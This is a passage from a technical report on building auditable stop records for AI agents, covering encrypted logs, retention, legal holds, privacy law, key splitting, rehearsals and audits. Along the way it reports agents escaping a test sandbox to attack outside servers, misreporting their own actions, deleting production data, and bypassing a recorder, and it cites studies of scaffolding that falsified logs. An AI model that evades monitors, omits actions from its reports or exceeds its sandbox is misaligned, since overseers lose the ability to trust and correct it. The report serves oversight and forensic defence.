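The auditor can't work back from an event key to the batch key, or use one event key to compute another.

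By contrast, anyone who has a batch key can compute every event key in the batch, because the event IDs needed for the second formula are readable in the log. If the thousand events were in ten batches of 100 and the three events were in different batches, handing over three batch keys would open 300 payloads instead of three. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a court order for a batch key would expose every payload in the batch, and they claim selective disclosure only for audits in which the operator cooperates. They suggest that future systems could prove that an event complied with a policy without revealing its payload.

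The shop could avoid batch keys by generating an independent random key for each event. Handing over one key by mistake would then expose one event instead of a whole batch. At 32 bytes each, a thousand keys would take up only 32 KB. But the shop would have to protect and back up every key, and a court could still order it to hand over the complete set.

Encrypting each event with its own key may still reveal too much. If the payload for refund 12 contained both the payment request and the complaint, an accountant who only wanted to check the amount would also learn about the illness. The shop should encrypt the two as separate payloads with separate keys.

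### What encryption leaves open

Encryption protects the payloads from a thief who copies the store but not the keys, but it doesn't protect an outsider against the shop, which holds the keys. Oswal objects to encrypted audit logs partly because the party under investigation can read everything while others depend on its cooperation. The shop could refuse to decrypt an embarrassing payload, or offer only harmless ones. Readable entries help because the auditor can choose which events to examine and will notice if the shop refuses to decrypt one. In the July investigation, OpenAI at first chose the transcripts itself, and the outside researchers had to ask for a broader set.

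Separate storage also adds another way to lose evidence, because the hashes can't be used to recover a destroyed payload or a lost master secret. The shop needs a second copy of the encrypted payloads elsewhere, and a backup of the master secret stored apart from both copies.

Analysing the payloads exposes them again. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) warns that outside safety-checking services can learn about an agent's private tasks, tool calls and history. It proposes having the service calculate a risk score from encrypted data while the readable text stays under the user's control. This could help the shop screen its agent's actions in advance, but an investigator who suspects a hidden instruction still has to read the complaint. If the shop wants a language model to help, it can run one on its own hardware, as Hugging Face did in July.

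### What the shop would keep for refund 12

| Information | Where it goes | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Amount, time and status | Log entry | Readable |
| Customer | Log entry | Fingerprint made with a secret key |
| Reason for the refund | Log entry | Code from a fixed list |
| Payment credential | Log entry | Identifier only, never the secret |
| Payment request and reply | Payload store | Encrypted, with separate keys |
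| Complaint 5120 | Payload store | Encrypted once, with its own key |
| Model's inputs for later refunds | Payload store | Encrypted, with a reference to the complaint |

An accountant can add up the refunds from the entries alone. If the payment provider disputes the amount, the shop can give it the keys to the payment request and reply. A security specialist looking for a hidden instruction needs the key to the complaint, and is the only one of the three who would learn about the customer's illness. The specialist doesn't need her name, so the shop can remove it from the copy it provides and let the auditor check the original if anyone questions the redaction.

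## Setting retention, deletion and access rules

The shop now holds an encrypted complaint about a customer's illness, perhaps a second copy in the snapshot, and a log that it can't edit. The longer it keeps these records, the more a thief could take, but if it deletes them too early, an investigator may find nothing. It needs fixed retention periods and a way to suspend deletion when something goes wrong.

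### A staged schedule

Payloads contain most of the personal data, and they usually become less useful as evidence within months. Event entries reveal less about any one person and stay useful for longer, for example to an auditor comparing one year's stops with the next. The shop can therefore delete payloads sooner than event entries. The periods below are illustrative. The last column applies them to run 87, which ended normally on March 2, 2026, the same day the shop's rule stopped run 88.

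| Material | Period | Deletion date for run 87 |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted payloads | 90 days | May 31, 2026 |
| Event entries | 18 months | September 2, 2027 |
| Batch hashes and timestamps | 6 years | March 2, 2032 |

Ezell and colleagues similarly recommend that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation needs more time. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its policies. They also suggest longer periods for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions, which is a reason for the shop to keep its records for more than 30 days.

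A 90-day retention period would just have covered the Australian Medicare case, where notification came 84 days after the agent's access, but one case is a weak basis for a rule. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even six months may be too short if an attacker gradually plants false information in an agent. A longer period would help with slow attacks, but it would also expose more customers' complaints if the records were stolen.

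### A stop that suspends deletion

A legal hold is an instruction to suspend normal deletion because someone may need the data in an investigation or lawsuit. For a stopped agent, the hold should begin with the stop order, because deletion often runs as a nightly job and removes the oldest evidence first. For example, a run on December 2, 2025 might have written a false note into the refund agent's memory. The 90-day retention period for that run's payloads ends on March 2, the day of the stop. If the hold starts only the next morning, the nightly job will already have deleted the text that would explain the note.

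At 14:07:30 the recorder should therefore suspend deletion of all the refund agent's data, whichever run it came from. Someone can narrow the hold once the event entries show which earlier material run 88 read.

| Date in 2026 | What happens to the data |
|---|---|
| March 2, 14:07:30 | The stop order suspends all deletion for the refund agent |
| March 5 | A manager narrows the hold to run 88, the second agent's run and the December run |
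| April 2 | The inquiry closes, but the hold continues because the shop has made an insurance claim |
| May 31 | Without the hold, the shop would delete run 88's payloads |
| June 1 | At the first review, the shop releases the December run, whose note proved harmless |
| September 15 | The insurer settles, and two people release the hold |
| September 29 | The shop destroys the keys to run 88's payloads and snapshot |

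The two weeks between release and deletion give others a chance to object. Run 88's event entries are still within their 18-month retention period, so they stay until September 2, 2027.

The shop's hold does not apply to other companies' copies. If its model provider deletes inputs after 30 days, the provider's copy of run 88 disappears on April 1, one day before the inquiry closes. The shop has to ask the provider to preserve that copy on the day of the stop. Some customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider stores nothing by default. As Ezell and colleagues acknowledge, a full investigation may then be impossible, unless the customer kept its own record.

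Automatic holds can also pile up, so that if false alarms stop an agent every week, its records are never deleted. Each hold needs a review date and a named person who can end it. If that person misses the date, the software should alert someone more senior instead of resuming deletion, since a few extra weeks of storage usually do less harm than losing the evidence for good. The manager who set the refund limit should not be one of the two people who release this hold.

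### A court order that overrode deletion promises

A court can impose a far broader hold. In *New York Times v. OpenAI*, a copyright case in New York, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI on May 13, 2025 to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The newspaper wanted evidence of users getting its articles through ChatGPT. OpenAI had told users that it removed deleted chats within 30 days, but the order applied even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

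OpenAI objected, and a district judge upheld the order. The duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, after about four and a half months, but the logs already preserved stayed under the court's control. OpenAI said it stored them separately and that only a small legal and security team could access them.

The order did not cover business customers with zero-retention agreements. They were safer than ordinary users because OpenAI had no log to preserve, whereas a court can override a promise to delete. The shop should therefore tell customers that it deletes complaints after 90 days unless the law or an investigation requires it to keep them. It can also make a broad order less likely if it can find and hold one run's data on the day of a dispute, because it then has a good argument that a court need not make it keep everything else.

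### What the AI Kill Switch Act would preserve

The *AI Kill Switch Act* would add a hold by government order. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on July 23, 2026, and it is not yet law. The bill would require a model's weights and telemetry to be preserved, but it sets no retention period and no limit to protect users' privacy. It also doesn't list what counts as telemetry, so companies could interpret the word as anything from usage counts and error rates to every user's prompts.

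The penalties give companies a reason to follow the broader reading. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a company that violates an emergency order could face up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. The bill excuses minor violations that a company corrects within 30 days, but a company that deletes the only copy of its data can't restore it. A cautious company would keep everything, and the bill has no procedure for releasing the data afterwards.

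The duty also starts only when the government issues an order. If a company kept telemetry for 30 days, its data from July 9, when OpenAI's agents took over the outside sandbox, would last until August 8. If the company learned of the incident on July 20, its report to the government would be due on August 4. Officials would then have four days to read the report, consult two other departments and issue the order. Requiring companies to preserve telemetry as soon as they learn of an incident would close most of this gap.

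The bill might not cover the July attack. It applies to sabotage of a shutdown, concealment from monitors, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, but only when these occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Yet the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) names the Hugging Face attack as one of two incidents whose problems the bill addresses.

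OpenAI's agents were taking a benchmark test when they attacked, and they pursued the test's goal throughout. Lieu's office could argue that the attack was not red-teaming, because the bill defines that as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's production servers were not part of one. But the attack might still count as "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. It would be safer for the bill to state that the exclusion ends when an agent affects a system outside the test.

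Information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws. The exemption would protect trade secrets and perhaps users, but it would also prevent a victim such as Hugging Face from using those laws to obtain the attacker's records.

### The EU's minimum period for logs

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum retention period for logs only for high-risk systems. Article 12, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024), requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation.

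Article 19 applies to providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. According to the text on the unofficial site artificialintelligenceact.eu, they must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the companies that use the system. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that none of these articles specifies fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. A company could therefore keep its logs for six months and still not know who allowed a payment.

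These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the Act, partly because the technical standards companies need were late. The regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review.

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as AI for hiring, education or credit assessment | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
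| Part of a product under EU safety law, such as a medical device | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The refund agent probably falls into neither group. If the shop later used an agent to decide which customers could pay in instalments, that might count as credit assessment, and from December 2027 the shop would have to keep the agent's logs for at least six months. The 18 months for event entries would satisfy this. The 90 days for payloads would be too short if payloads count as automatically generated logs, but Article 12 does not settle whether they do.

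### Storage limitation and the right to erasure

Data protection law, by contrast, limits how long the shop may keep personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets a company keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose of the data requires. The regulation sets no number of days, so the shop has to choose a period and justify it. The shop could base the period on how long customers and banks usually take to report a wrong refund. "We might need it one day" is a poor reason because it would justify any period.

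Keeping complaint 5120 needs a stronger justification because it mentions Parkinson's disease. The GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless a specific exception applies. The exception for data needed for legal claims fits the hold on run 88 fairly well. It fits the ordinary 90-day retention period much less well, because no claim exists when a run ends normally. The shop could look for another exception, remove health details from ordinary payloads or shorten the period, and it should take legal advice before choosing.

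People can also ask a company to erase their data under Article 17. If the customer asks on May 4, 2026, while the hold is in force, the shop normally has a month to respond. It can refuse to erase data it needs for the insurance claim, but this exception covers only that data. If the agent's live memory contains the note "customer has Parkinson's", the shop should delete that copy because the snapshot already preserves the note as evidence. If the security specialist finds no hidden instruction in the complaint, the shop may no longer need the full text and might have to erase it before September.

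Another exception to the GDPR's right to erasure applies when a law requires the company to keep the data. The AI Act requires the company to keep it for six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Each law's exception therefore depends on the other law. The shop can mostly avoid this conflict by keeping names and complaints out of the entries it has to retain.

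This second exception covers only duties under EU or member-state law, so an American court order, or an order under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, would not be enough by itself. A company with European users would have to rely on another ground, such as its need to defend a legal claim, and might have to explain to a European regulator why it kept data a user had asked it to erase.

### When coded data still counts as personal

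The shop's log refers to customers by a fingerprint made with a secret key. The EU's Court of Justice held on September 4, 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, that the legal status of such codes depends partly on who has them. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from people affected by a bank's collapse. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, which could not see the list matching codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected that the SRB had not told the commenters about Deloitte.

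The court held that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people behind it. But the agency could identify them, so the comments remained personal data for the agency. It had to tell people about likely recipients when it collected their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

For the shop, the order number in the entry for refund 12 is personal data, and so are the fingerprints, because the shop has the secret key. An outside specialist who receives only codes and a complaint without names might be in Deloitte's position, unless the complaint's details identify the customer. Either way, the shop should tell customers in its privacy notice that accountants, insurers and security specialists may receive their data.

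The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, takes a strict view of hashes on blockchains. The final version of its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) dates from July 7. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026), a trade-press account, even a hash made with a secret key is personal data, and companies should generally keep personal data off a blockchain if storing it there conflicts with data protection principles. This is compatible with the court's ruling as long as somebody holds the key, but it is less clear what happens once nobody does. The board's separate draft guidelines on anonymisation are open for comment until October 30, 2026.

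A company can't excuse itself by saying its technology makes erasure impossible. PPC Land reports that the board wants no personal data on the chain if no technical solution guarantees the right retention period. The guidelines are about blockchains with many participants, so they apply only by analogy to the shop, which runs its own log. The analogy is close because the shop has also chosen a design in which it can't remove an entry without the removal being detectable.

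### Destroying a key instead of an entry

The shop can erase the complaint without changing its log, because the complaint is in the payload store. If the shop destroys the payload's key, every encrypted copy becomes unreadable, including copies in backups that are hard to edit. The log keeps the payload's hash, so an auditor can still check the chain but can no longer read the text.

Deleting a key erases a payload only if the key can't be derived again. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, each event key is derived from a batch key, so deleting an event key achieves nothing while the batch key exists. Deleting the batch key also achieves nothing while the master secret exists, because the master secret can reproduce it. The table compares ways of erasing one payload from a batch of 100.

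| Source of the keys | What the shop must destroy | Effect on other payloads |
|---|---|---|
| One master secret for everything | The master secret | All payloads in every batch become unreadable |
| A random key for each batch | The batch key, after re-encrypting the other 99 payloads with a new one | None, if the re-encryption works |
| A random key for each event | That event's key | None |

Re-encryption doesn't break the log, because the payload hashes cover the readable text, not its encrypted form. But the shop has to decrypt 99 payloads to erase one, and a mistake could destroy evidence under a hold. If the shop expects erasure requests, it should generate a random key for each payload from the start.

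Backups of the keys can undo the deletion. If the shop backs up its key store every night and keeps the backups for 30 days, the keys it destroys on September 29 remain recoverable until October 29, and erasure takes effect only then. An auditor who received a key may still have it, so the shop needs a list of everyone it gave a key. According to PPC Land, the guidelines require erasure to be effective, which can include erasing copies that other parties hold.

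The legal effect of destroying a key is unsettled. Bindschaedler and colleagues present key destruction as a practical method but don't claim that it satisfies the GDPR. In their view, compliance depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata can identify someone. PPC Land reports that the board is also concerned that encrypted data stays unintelligible only until someone breaks the encryption. The shop can reduce this risk by deleting the encrypted payload as well, which is possible because the payload is outside the log. The risk then remains only for copies that the shop has missed.

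The hash that remains in the log is a subtler problem. The board views commitments more favourably. These are values that fix some data without revealing it. If a commitment hides the data perfectly and the company deletes both the original data and the secret value used with it, nobody can reverse what remains or link it to a person. The shop's payload hashes, which include a random value, come close to this.

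With a random value of 16 bytes, nobody can realistically test guesses once the value is gone, but the hiding is not perfect. Someone with unlimited computing power could try all 2¹²⁸ random values with each possible complaint, and almost certainly only the true complaint would match the hash. With a random value of 64 bytes, there are 2⁵¹² possibilities but only 2²⁵⁶ hashes, so each possible complaint would match the hash with about 2²⁵⁶ random values, and a match would not show which complaint was the true one. This assumes that the hash function behaves like an ideal one. The longer value adds only 48 bytes per payload, so it is worth using even if no regulator has yet accepted it. The shop has to encrypt the random value together with the payload so that destroying the key removes both.

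### Removing old entries without breaking the log

The shop must also delete event entries eventually, even though the log is append-only. EDPB (2026) notes that blockchains have no default process for deleting transactions, but the shop controls its own log and can build such a process.

The simplest method is to delete whole batches when their 18-month retention period ends. Before the deletion, the recorder adds an entry listing each batch's number, entry count and hash, along with the retention rule that applies. A later auditor starts from the oldest remaining batch and compares the hash of the batch before it with the copy the shop stored externally. If the hashes match and the dates fit the rule, the gap is a scheduled deletion. A gap without a deletion entry needs an explanation.

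A hold may cover only some entries in a batch. For example, it might cover 60 entries from run 88 but not the other 40, which belong to other customers' refunds. The shop can keep the 60 in full and replace each of the others with its hash. It can still prove that each of the 60 belongs to the batch, because the Merkle tree needs only hashes for the rest. The deleted entries are hard to recover by guessing their contents and checking the guesses against the hashes, because each entry contained a payload hash that nobody can reconstruct. This protection fails if the payload or a copy of the entry survives elsewhere.

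Locks on write-once storage have to follow the same schedule. If the shop locks its entries for ten years, it can't delete them after 18 months, even if its policy requires it. It should set each lock to end on the planned deletion date and extend it for entries under a hold. Many services let an owner lengthen a lock but not shorten it, so it is safer to make the initial lock too short than too long.

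### Who may read the record

A stop should preserve more data without giving more people access to it. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who targets a system only because the incident report will reveal confidential information. If every stop at the shop gave a dozen people access to the payloads, a rival could provoke a stop and then obtain the data through one careless or bribed employee.

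| Reader | Without further approval | With joint approval |
|---|---|---|
| On-call responder | Event entries and list of unfinished actions | Payloads from the stopped run |
| Accountant | Amounts, times and statuses | Payment requests and replies |
| Security specialist | Event entries for the run | Model inputs and complaints, with names removed |
| Insurer's auditor | Event entries for the run, with proofs | Payloads that the auditor selects |
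| Storage administrator | Encrypted files only | Nothing more |
| The refund agent | Nothing | Nothing |

The agent needs its own row because, with access to the records, it could learn which limits and monitors had caught it. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows the reporting scheme may design attacks that leave no trace in it. An agent that helps analyse records is another risk, since a hidden instruction in a complaint could cause it to disclose what it reads. The shop should give such an agent only the payloads it needs for its task, and no tool that can send data outside.

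Customers have their own right of access under the GDPR. When the customer behind refund 12 asks what the shop stores about her, the shop can compute the fingerprint of her phone number and search the log for it. Computing the fingerprint requires the fingerprint key, so the shop should keep that key until the last entries that use it are deleted.

### Requiring two people to open a payload

The shop can enforce the rule that two people must approve each reading by encrypting all the payload keys with one locking key and splitting that key among three people, so that any two can rebuild it. A written rule alone does little if one administrator can ignore it. Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a key in 1979. It sets the key as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, then gives each person a different point on the line. Any two people can combine their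 points to find the line and recover the key, but one person can't narrow down the key because a single point fits every possible value.

In a toy version, all numbers run from 0 to 10 and start again at 0 after 10. The key is 7, and the line rises by a secret 4 at each step:

```
share(x)  =  7 + 4x, counting from 0 again after 10

share(1) = 0      share(2) = 4      share(3) = 8
```

The holders of shares 1 and 3 see a rise of 8 over two steps, or 4 per step. Going back one step from share 1 gives them the key, 0 − 4, which wraps around to 7. The holder of share 2 alone knows only that the line passes through 4, so the key could be any number from 0 to 10. A real system uses numbers of about 77 digits.

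The shares could go to the head of security, the person responsible for data protection and the outside accountant. The customer-service manager shouldn't have one, because the investigation may concern that manager's decisions. With three holders, the shop can still read its payloads if one is ill or loses a share. The holders should combine their shares inside a separate key service that opens the requested payload and then discards the locking key. Otherwise, the first approved reading would give someone the key to every payload.

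Getting two signatures takes time, and at night a responder may need a payload immediately to find out whether the second agent is still writing to customers. The shop can allow one person to open payloads from the stopped run in an emergency, if the key service alerts the other two at once and they review the access the next day. If emergency access becomes routine, the shop should check whether the readable entries should include more information for responders.

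### Logging each reading

The key service should write an entry before it opens a payload, for the same reason that the recorder writes a request entry before a payment. An entry for the security specialist might look like this, with invented values:

```
ACCESS ENTRY 12
Time           March 9, 2026, 10:42:07 UTC
Reader         staff code S-31, security specialist
Payload        complaint 5120, name removed
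Purpose        check for hidden instructions, run 88
Approved by    staff codes S-04 and S-19
Form           on screen; no key released
```

The last field determines how much the log can show later. If the specialist reads the complaint on a screen that the shop controls, the log records each reading. If an auditor receives the key, the log records only its release, not the readings that follow. Even on a controlled screen, someone can photograph the complaint. The access log is therefore good evidence of who could have leaked a complaint, but much weaker evidence of who actually leaked it.

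The shop should keep the access log separate from the stop record but give it the same protection, including outside copies of its hashes. The log is also personal data about staff. Its purpose field, like the reason field for refunds, should accept only fixed codes. The shop can keep access entries for as long as event entries, and someone outside the investigating team should check them every month for reads without an open case, repeated emergency access, or one person opening far more complaints than the task requires.

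## Testing and auditing the record

The shop has rules for writing, protecting and opening its stop record, but nobody has tried to use the record yet. The shop can test it before the next emergency by stopping a test agent and asking an outsider to work out from the record what happened.

Many companies haven't even tested whether they can halt an AI system. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, surveyed more than 3,400 people in these fields. ISACA's *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026) reports that 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% had a documented shutdown process that their organization tested regularly.

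### Rehearsing a stop

For the rehearsal, the shop runs the refund agent with invented customers, a simulated payment provider and a simulated mail service. The agent starts on twenty complaints, and someone halts it partway through without warning the team that runs it. At that moment, at least one reply from the provider should be missing and a second agent should be running, because these conditions made the real stop hard to reconstruct.

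The correct answers should come from the simulated services, not from the agent. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' own reports with their logs in 5,115 sessions and found that the average report referred to only 9.4% of the actions. Some omissions are unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and a report has to be shorter than a log. But agents also misreport what they did. For this reason, when Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents offline in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), they had a program judge the harm from the final state of the test environment.

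They have released their rebuilt incidents, so a company that uses coding agents could also use them to practice halting an agent in the middle of a realistic accident. In the incident based on the Replit case, current models still deleted the production data in about half of the runs.

The person who reads the record should not have watched the run, built the agent or designed the record. They receive the stop record and the material it refers to, under the normal access rules, and answer the seven questions. The clock should start when they ask for access, because waiting for two people to approve a payload is part of the delay in a real investigation. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

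| Question | Correct answer | Reader's answer | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what ordered the stop, and why? | Test manager, planned halt | Correct | 4 |
| Which agent, version and configuration was running? | Scaffolding 3.3, system prompt 9 | Correct | 6 |
| What was the agent doing, and what had it read? | Refunding customer 11 after reading a recall notice | Correct | 21 |
| Which actions did it take? | 26 calls, and one e-mail by the second agent | Wrong, missed the e-mail | 12 |
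| Under whose authority? | Refund limit, version 5 | Correct | 15 |
| What effects remain? | Ten refunds and one e-mail | Wrong, missed the e-mail | 30 |
| Did the stop work? | The second agent halted five seconds late | Could not tell | 18 |

The reader got four of the seven right in 106 minutes. The shop should count "could not tell" separately from wrong answers, because an investigator who knows that evidence is missing can look for it elsewhere. All three failures here happened because the second agent's activity never reached the recorder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes the operator of the software that coordinates several agents responsible for keeping their audit trails coherent, and the operator here is the shop.

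A single rehearsal can't show whether a wrong answer came from a bad record or a careless reader, but if three readers fail the same question, the record is probably at fault. Some rehearsals should also use a record in which someone has deleted or changed an entry.

### How well readers do

No published study appears to have halted an agent and scored how well an outsider could answer such questions from the record. The closest is *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which gave the records of coding agents to language models and human volunteers. In 74% to 91% of the runs, three models named the software fault the agent had been working on. They were much worse at noticing tampering, which the study tested by removing, changing or inventing one item in each of 115 records and mixing the altered records with the originals.

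| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini would have looked like the best auditor if the test had used only altered records, so the shop's rehearsals need unaltered ones too. The volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers, and professional auditors might do better. The alterations were made carefully, and readers would probably notice cruder ones more often.

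The models also overestimated the share of their citations that were corroborated, meaning supported by more than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. In a rehearsal, the reader should therefore name the entry behind each answer, and someone else should check which program or company wrote that entry.

*Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) tried to reconstruct three publicly reported incidents, including the Replit deletion. The reconstructions scored 57.1% for completeness, against 71.1% for comparable synthetic cases. The real incidents lacked evidence of what the agent was authorized to do, which the designers of the synthetic cases had always included. Three cases are too few to estimate a general rate, but the shop should expect to reconstruct a real stop less completely than a rehearsed one. Public accounts also contain errors. Wang and colleagues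 corrected 76 of 253 incident records after checking more detailed sources, usually because a number, date or model name was wrong.

### The audit in order

Rehearsals show whether people can use the record, and audits check whether it can be trusted. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends defining what the audit will test before anyone reads the evidence. This means naming the policy and its version, the actions and dates covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For example, an auditor can find the claim "The log contains every refund that the agent made on March 2, 2026" supported, contradicted or undecidable, whereas "Our logs are complete" is too vague to test.

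The auditor can then work through six steps.

1. Confirm which recorders and keys are authoritative. The best source is a list of recorders, public keys and their dates of use that the shop gave its accountant before the stop. Without one, the shop could present a second log with a new key, and it would pass the next step.
2. Recompute the hashes from the stored entries, using software that the shop did not supply. A mismatch can come from a difference in encoding, so the auditor should rule that out before suspecting anyone.
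3. Check the signatures and the outside copies. The auditor should get the batch hashes and entry counts from the accountant, and ask about any hash that arrived late.
4. Look for gaps in numbering and time. These include missing numbers, requests without results, agents with no recorded halt, and long silences.
5. Sample the payloads. The auditor chooses them, decrypts each one, compares its hash with the entry and reads enough to see whether the text is complete.
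6. Check that prohibited data are absent. The auditor searches the readable entries for passwords, names and health details, and tries to open a payload whose deletion date has passed. If it opens, the deletion failed.

Some gaps in step 4, such as a missing approval, could mean either that a phase never happened or that it wasn't recorded. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that telling the two apart may require explicit markers for the start and end of each phase.

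Auditors can also compare two records of the same run to look for signs of tampering. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the OpenClaw agent, treats tool calls that appear in the logs but not in the session transcript as a possible sign that someone edited the transcript. It also warns that the main agent's instructions can appear in a helper agent's transcript as messages from the user, so an auditor might blame a person for something the main agent requested.

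The rarer the fault an auditor wants to find, the larger the sample in step 5 needs to be. If 10% of the payloads in a large log were unreadable, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. If only 2% were unreadable, the chance would fall to about 45%. It makes sense to read every payload from the minutes around the stop and sample the rest.

Any language model that helps the auditor should come from a different family than the refund agent's. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) argues that when two agents built on the same model confirm each other, they count as one opinion. This conclusion comes from a mathematical model of audits, not from a test, but it fits the July investigation, in which GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was analysing.

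### What an intact chain can leave out

Suppose the refund agent had written a script that called the payment provider directly with the shop's credential. The recorder would not have received the call, so it would have written no entry. The numbering would still have no gap, every hash would match and the signatures would be genuine.

Dai and colleagues tested a similar weakness by making an agent's scaffolding falsify its own record as it ran. In 14 runs the scaffolding left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The scaffolding's hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

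Records can also lose events when nobody has tampered with them. In one set of 28 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, 19 of the saved records lacked tool calls the model had made. If the model sent several calls in one reply, the scaffolding rejected the reply and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. The rejected calls had no external effect, but an investigator looking for attempts to get around a limit would have missed them. Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

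*The agents used better integrity primitives*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a similar objection to the investigation of the July attack, that nobody can prove the transcripts were complete or unaltered. This is true, but the outside investigators did estimate how much was missing by comparing the transcripts with the message board.

The shop can make omissions less likely by giving the agent only one route to the provider. Security engineers call this complete mediation, and Surapani and colleagues apply it to agents by checking each tool call at the moment of use. If only a gateway that reports to the recorder holds the payment credential, the agent's script can't bypass the gateway to make a refund. A gateway described by Nian and colleagues added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds per call. The auditor still has to check that no other route exists, and can't do so from the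 shop's own log.

### Records that someone else wrote

The auditor should compare the log with records that the agent's operator did not write, and get those records directly from whoever holds them. A copy downloaded by the operator is weaker evidence because the operator could have edited it.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Payment provider's list | Refunds without an entry in the log | Payments through another provider |
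| Mail provider's log | E-mails that never reached the recorder | Messages through another service |
| Cloud provider's logs | Servers started and credentials used | What a program did inside a server |
| Network records from the hosting company | Connections to unexpected addresses | The purpose and any encrypted content |
| Model provider's stored calls | Replies that the scaffolding left out | What the tools did |

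The comparison has to run in both directions. An action that appears only in the outside record was omitted from the log, and one that appears only in the log may never have happened. Financial auditors test for both problems and call these tests completeness and occurrence.

Dai and colleagues measured how well this works. They had a separate program record all traffic between the scaffolding and the model, every process the agent started, and every file it changed. They then compared this record with the agent's own, item by item.

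| Test | Alterations found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Five record formats, some exemptions added later | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |

The test with fixed rules is stronger evidence than the test with five formats, in which the comparison flagged 37 clean records until the researchers read them and added exemptions. The model provider's stored copies of 708 calls exactly matched the second record, which is good evidence that nobody had rewritten the second record. All the runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so a refund agent that works all afternoon might produce more false alarms.

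Checking the record requires evidence beyond a second copy of what the model received. In 11 runs, the scaffolding changed a failed software test result to a pass before it reached the model or the record. The log of model traffic contained the same false result, and only the process log revealed the error. The shop likewise needs the provider's own list of payments, because a copy of the replies the agent received could repeat an error introduced before they reached it.

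### Thirteen refunds against twelve

At the moment of the stop, the shop's log shows 12 confirmed refunds totalling €2,160. The payment provider's list for the same credential shows 13, totalling €2,340. The extra €180 could be a refund whose confirmation never arrived, or one that bypassed the recorder. The auditor can find out which by matching the identifiers the shop attached to its requests.

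| Provider's list | Shop's log at the stop | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 12 refunds | A request and a confirmation for each | The records agree |
| One refund of €180 | A request without a result | Refund 13, recorded but not confirmed |
| Nothing | A request and a timeout | Refund 14, still open |
| Nothing | No request, but a place in the saved queue | Refund 15, apparently never sent |

The recorder had therefore captured all 13 payments and was missing only the confirmation of one. This supports the claim that the log contains every refund, provided the agent had no other way to pay customers. If the agent could also have used a second provider, the auditor needs that provider's list before reaching a verdict.

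Suppose the thirteenth refund's identifier does not appear in the log. The hash chain would still be intact, but the auditor could not yet blame the agent. Zhao gives an invented example in which a signed log contains three e-mails while the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. A person might have sent the fourth from the same account, so the verdict on that e-mail is undecidable until another record identifies the sender. The shop could ask the provider which network address the thirteenth refund request came from. If it came from the agent's server and nobody else had access to that server, the claim is false, however many other refunds match.

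Comparing totals isn't enough. If one €180 refund bypassed the recorder and the log wrongly listed a different €180 refund as confirmed, the counts and sums would still match. A provider may also list refunds by the day the money moved or in another time zone, so the auditor should request the provider's records for a few days on either side of the stop.

### What hardware attestation would add

Hardware attestation is a form of remote attestation that relies on the processor. The shop's gateway would run in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor protected even from the machine's operating system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the processor measures the loaded software and signs a report with a key traceable to the chip's manufacturer. The auditor then compares the measurement with the one for the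 approved version.

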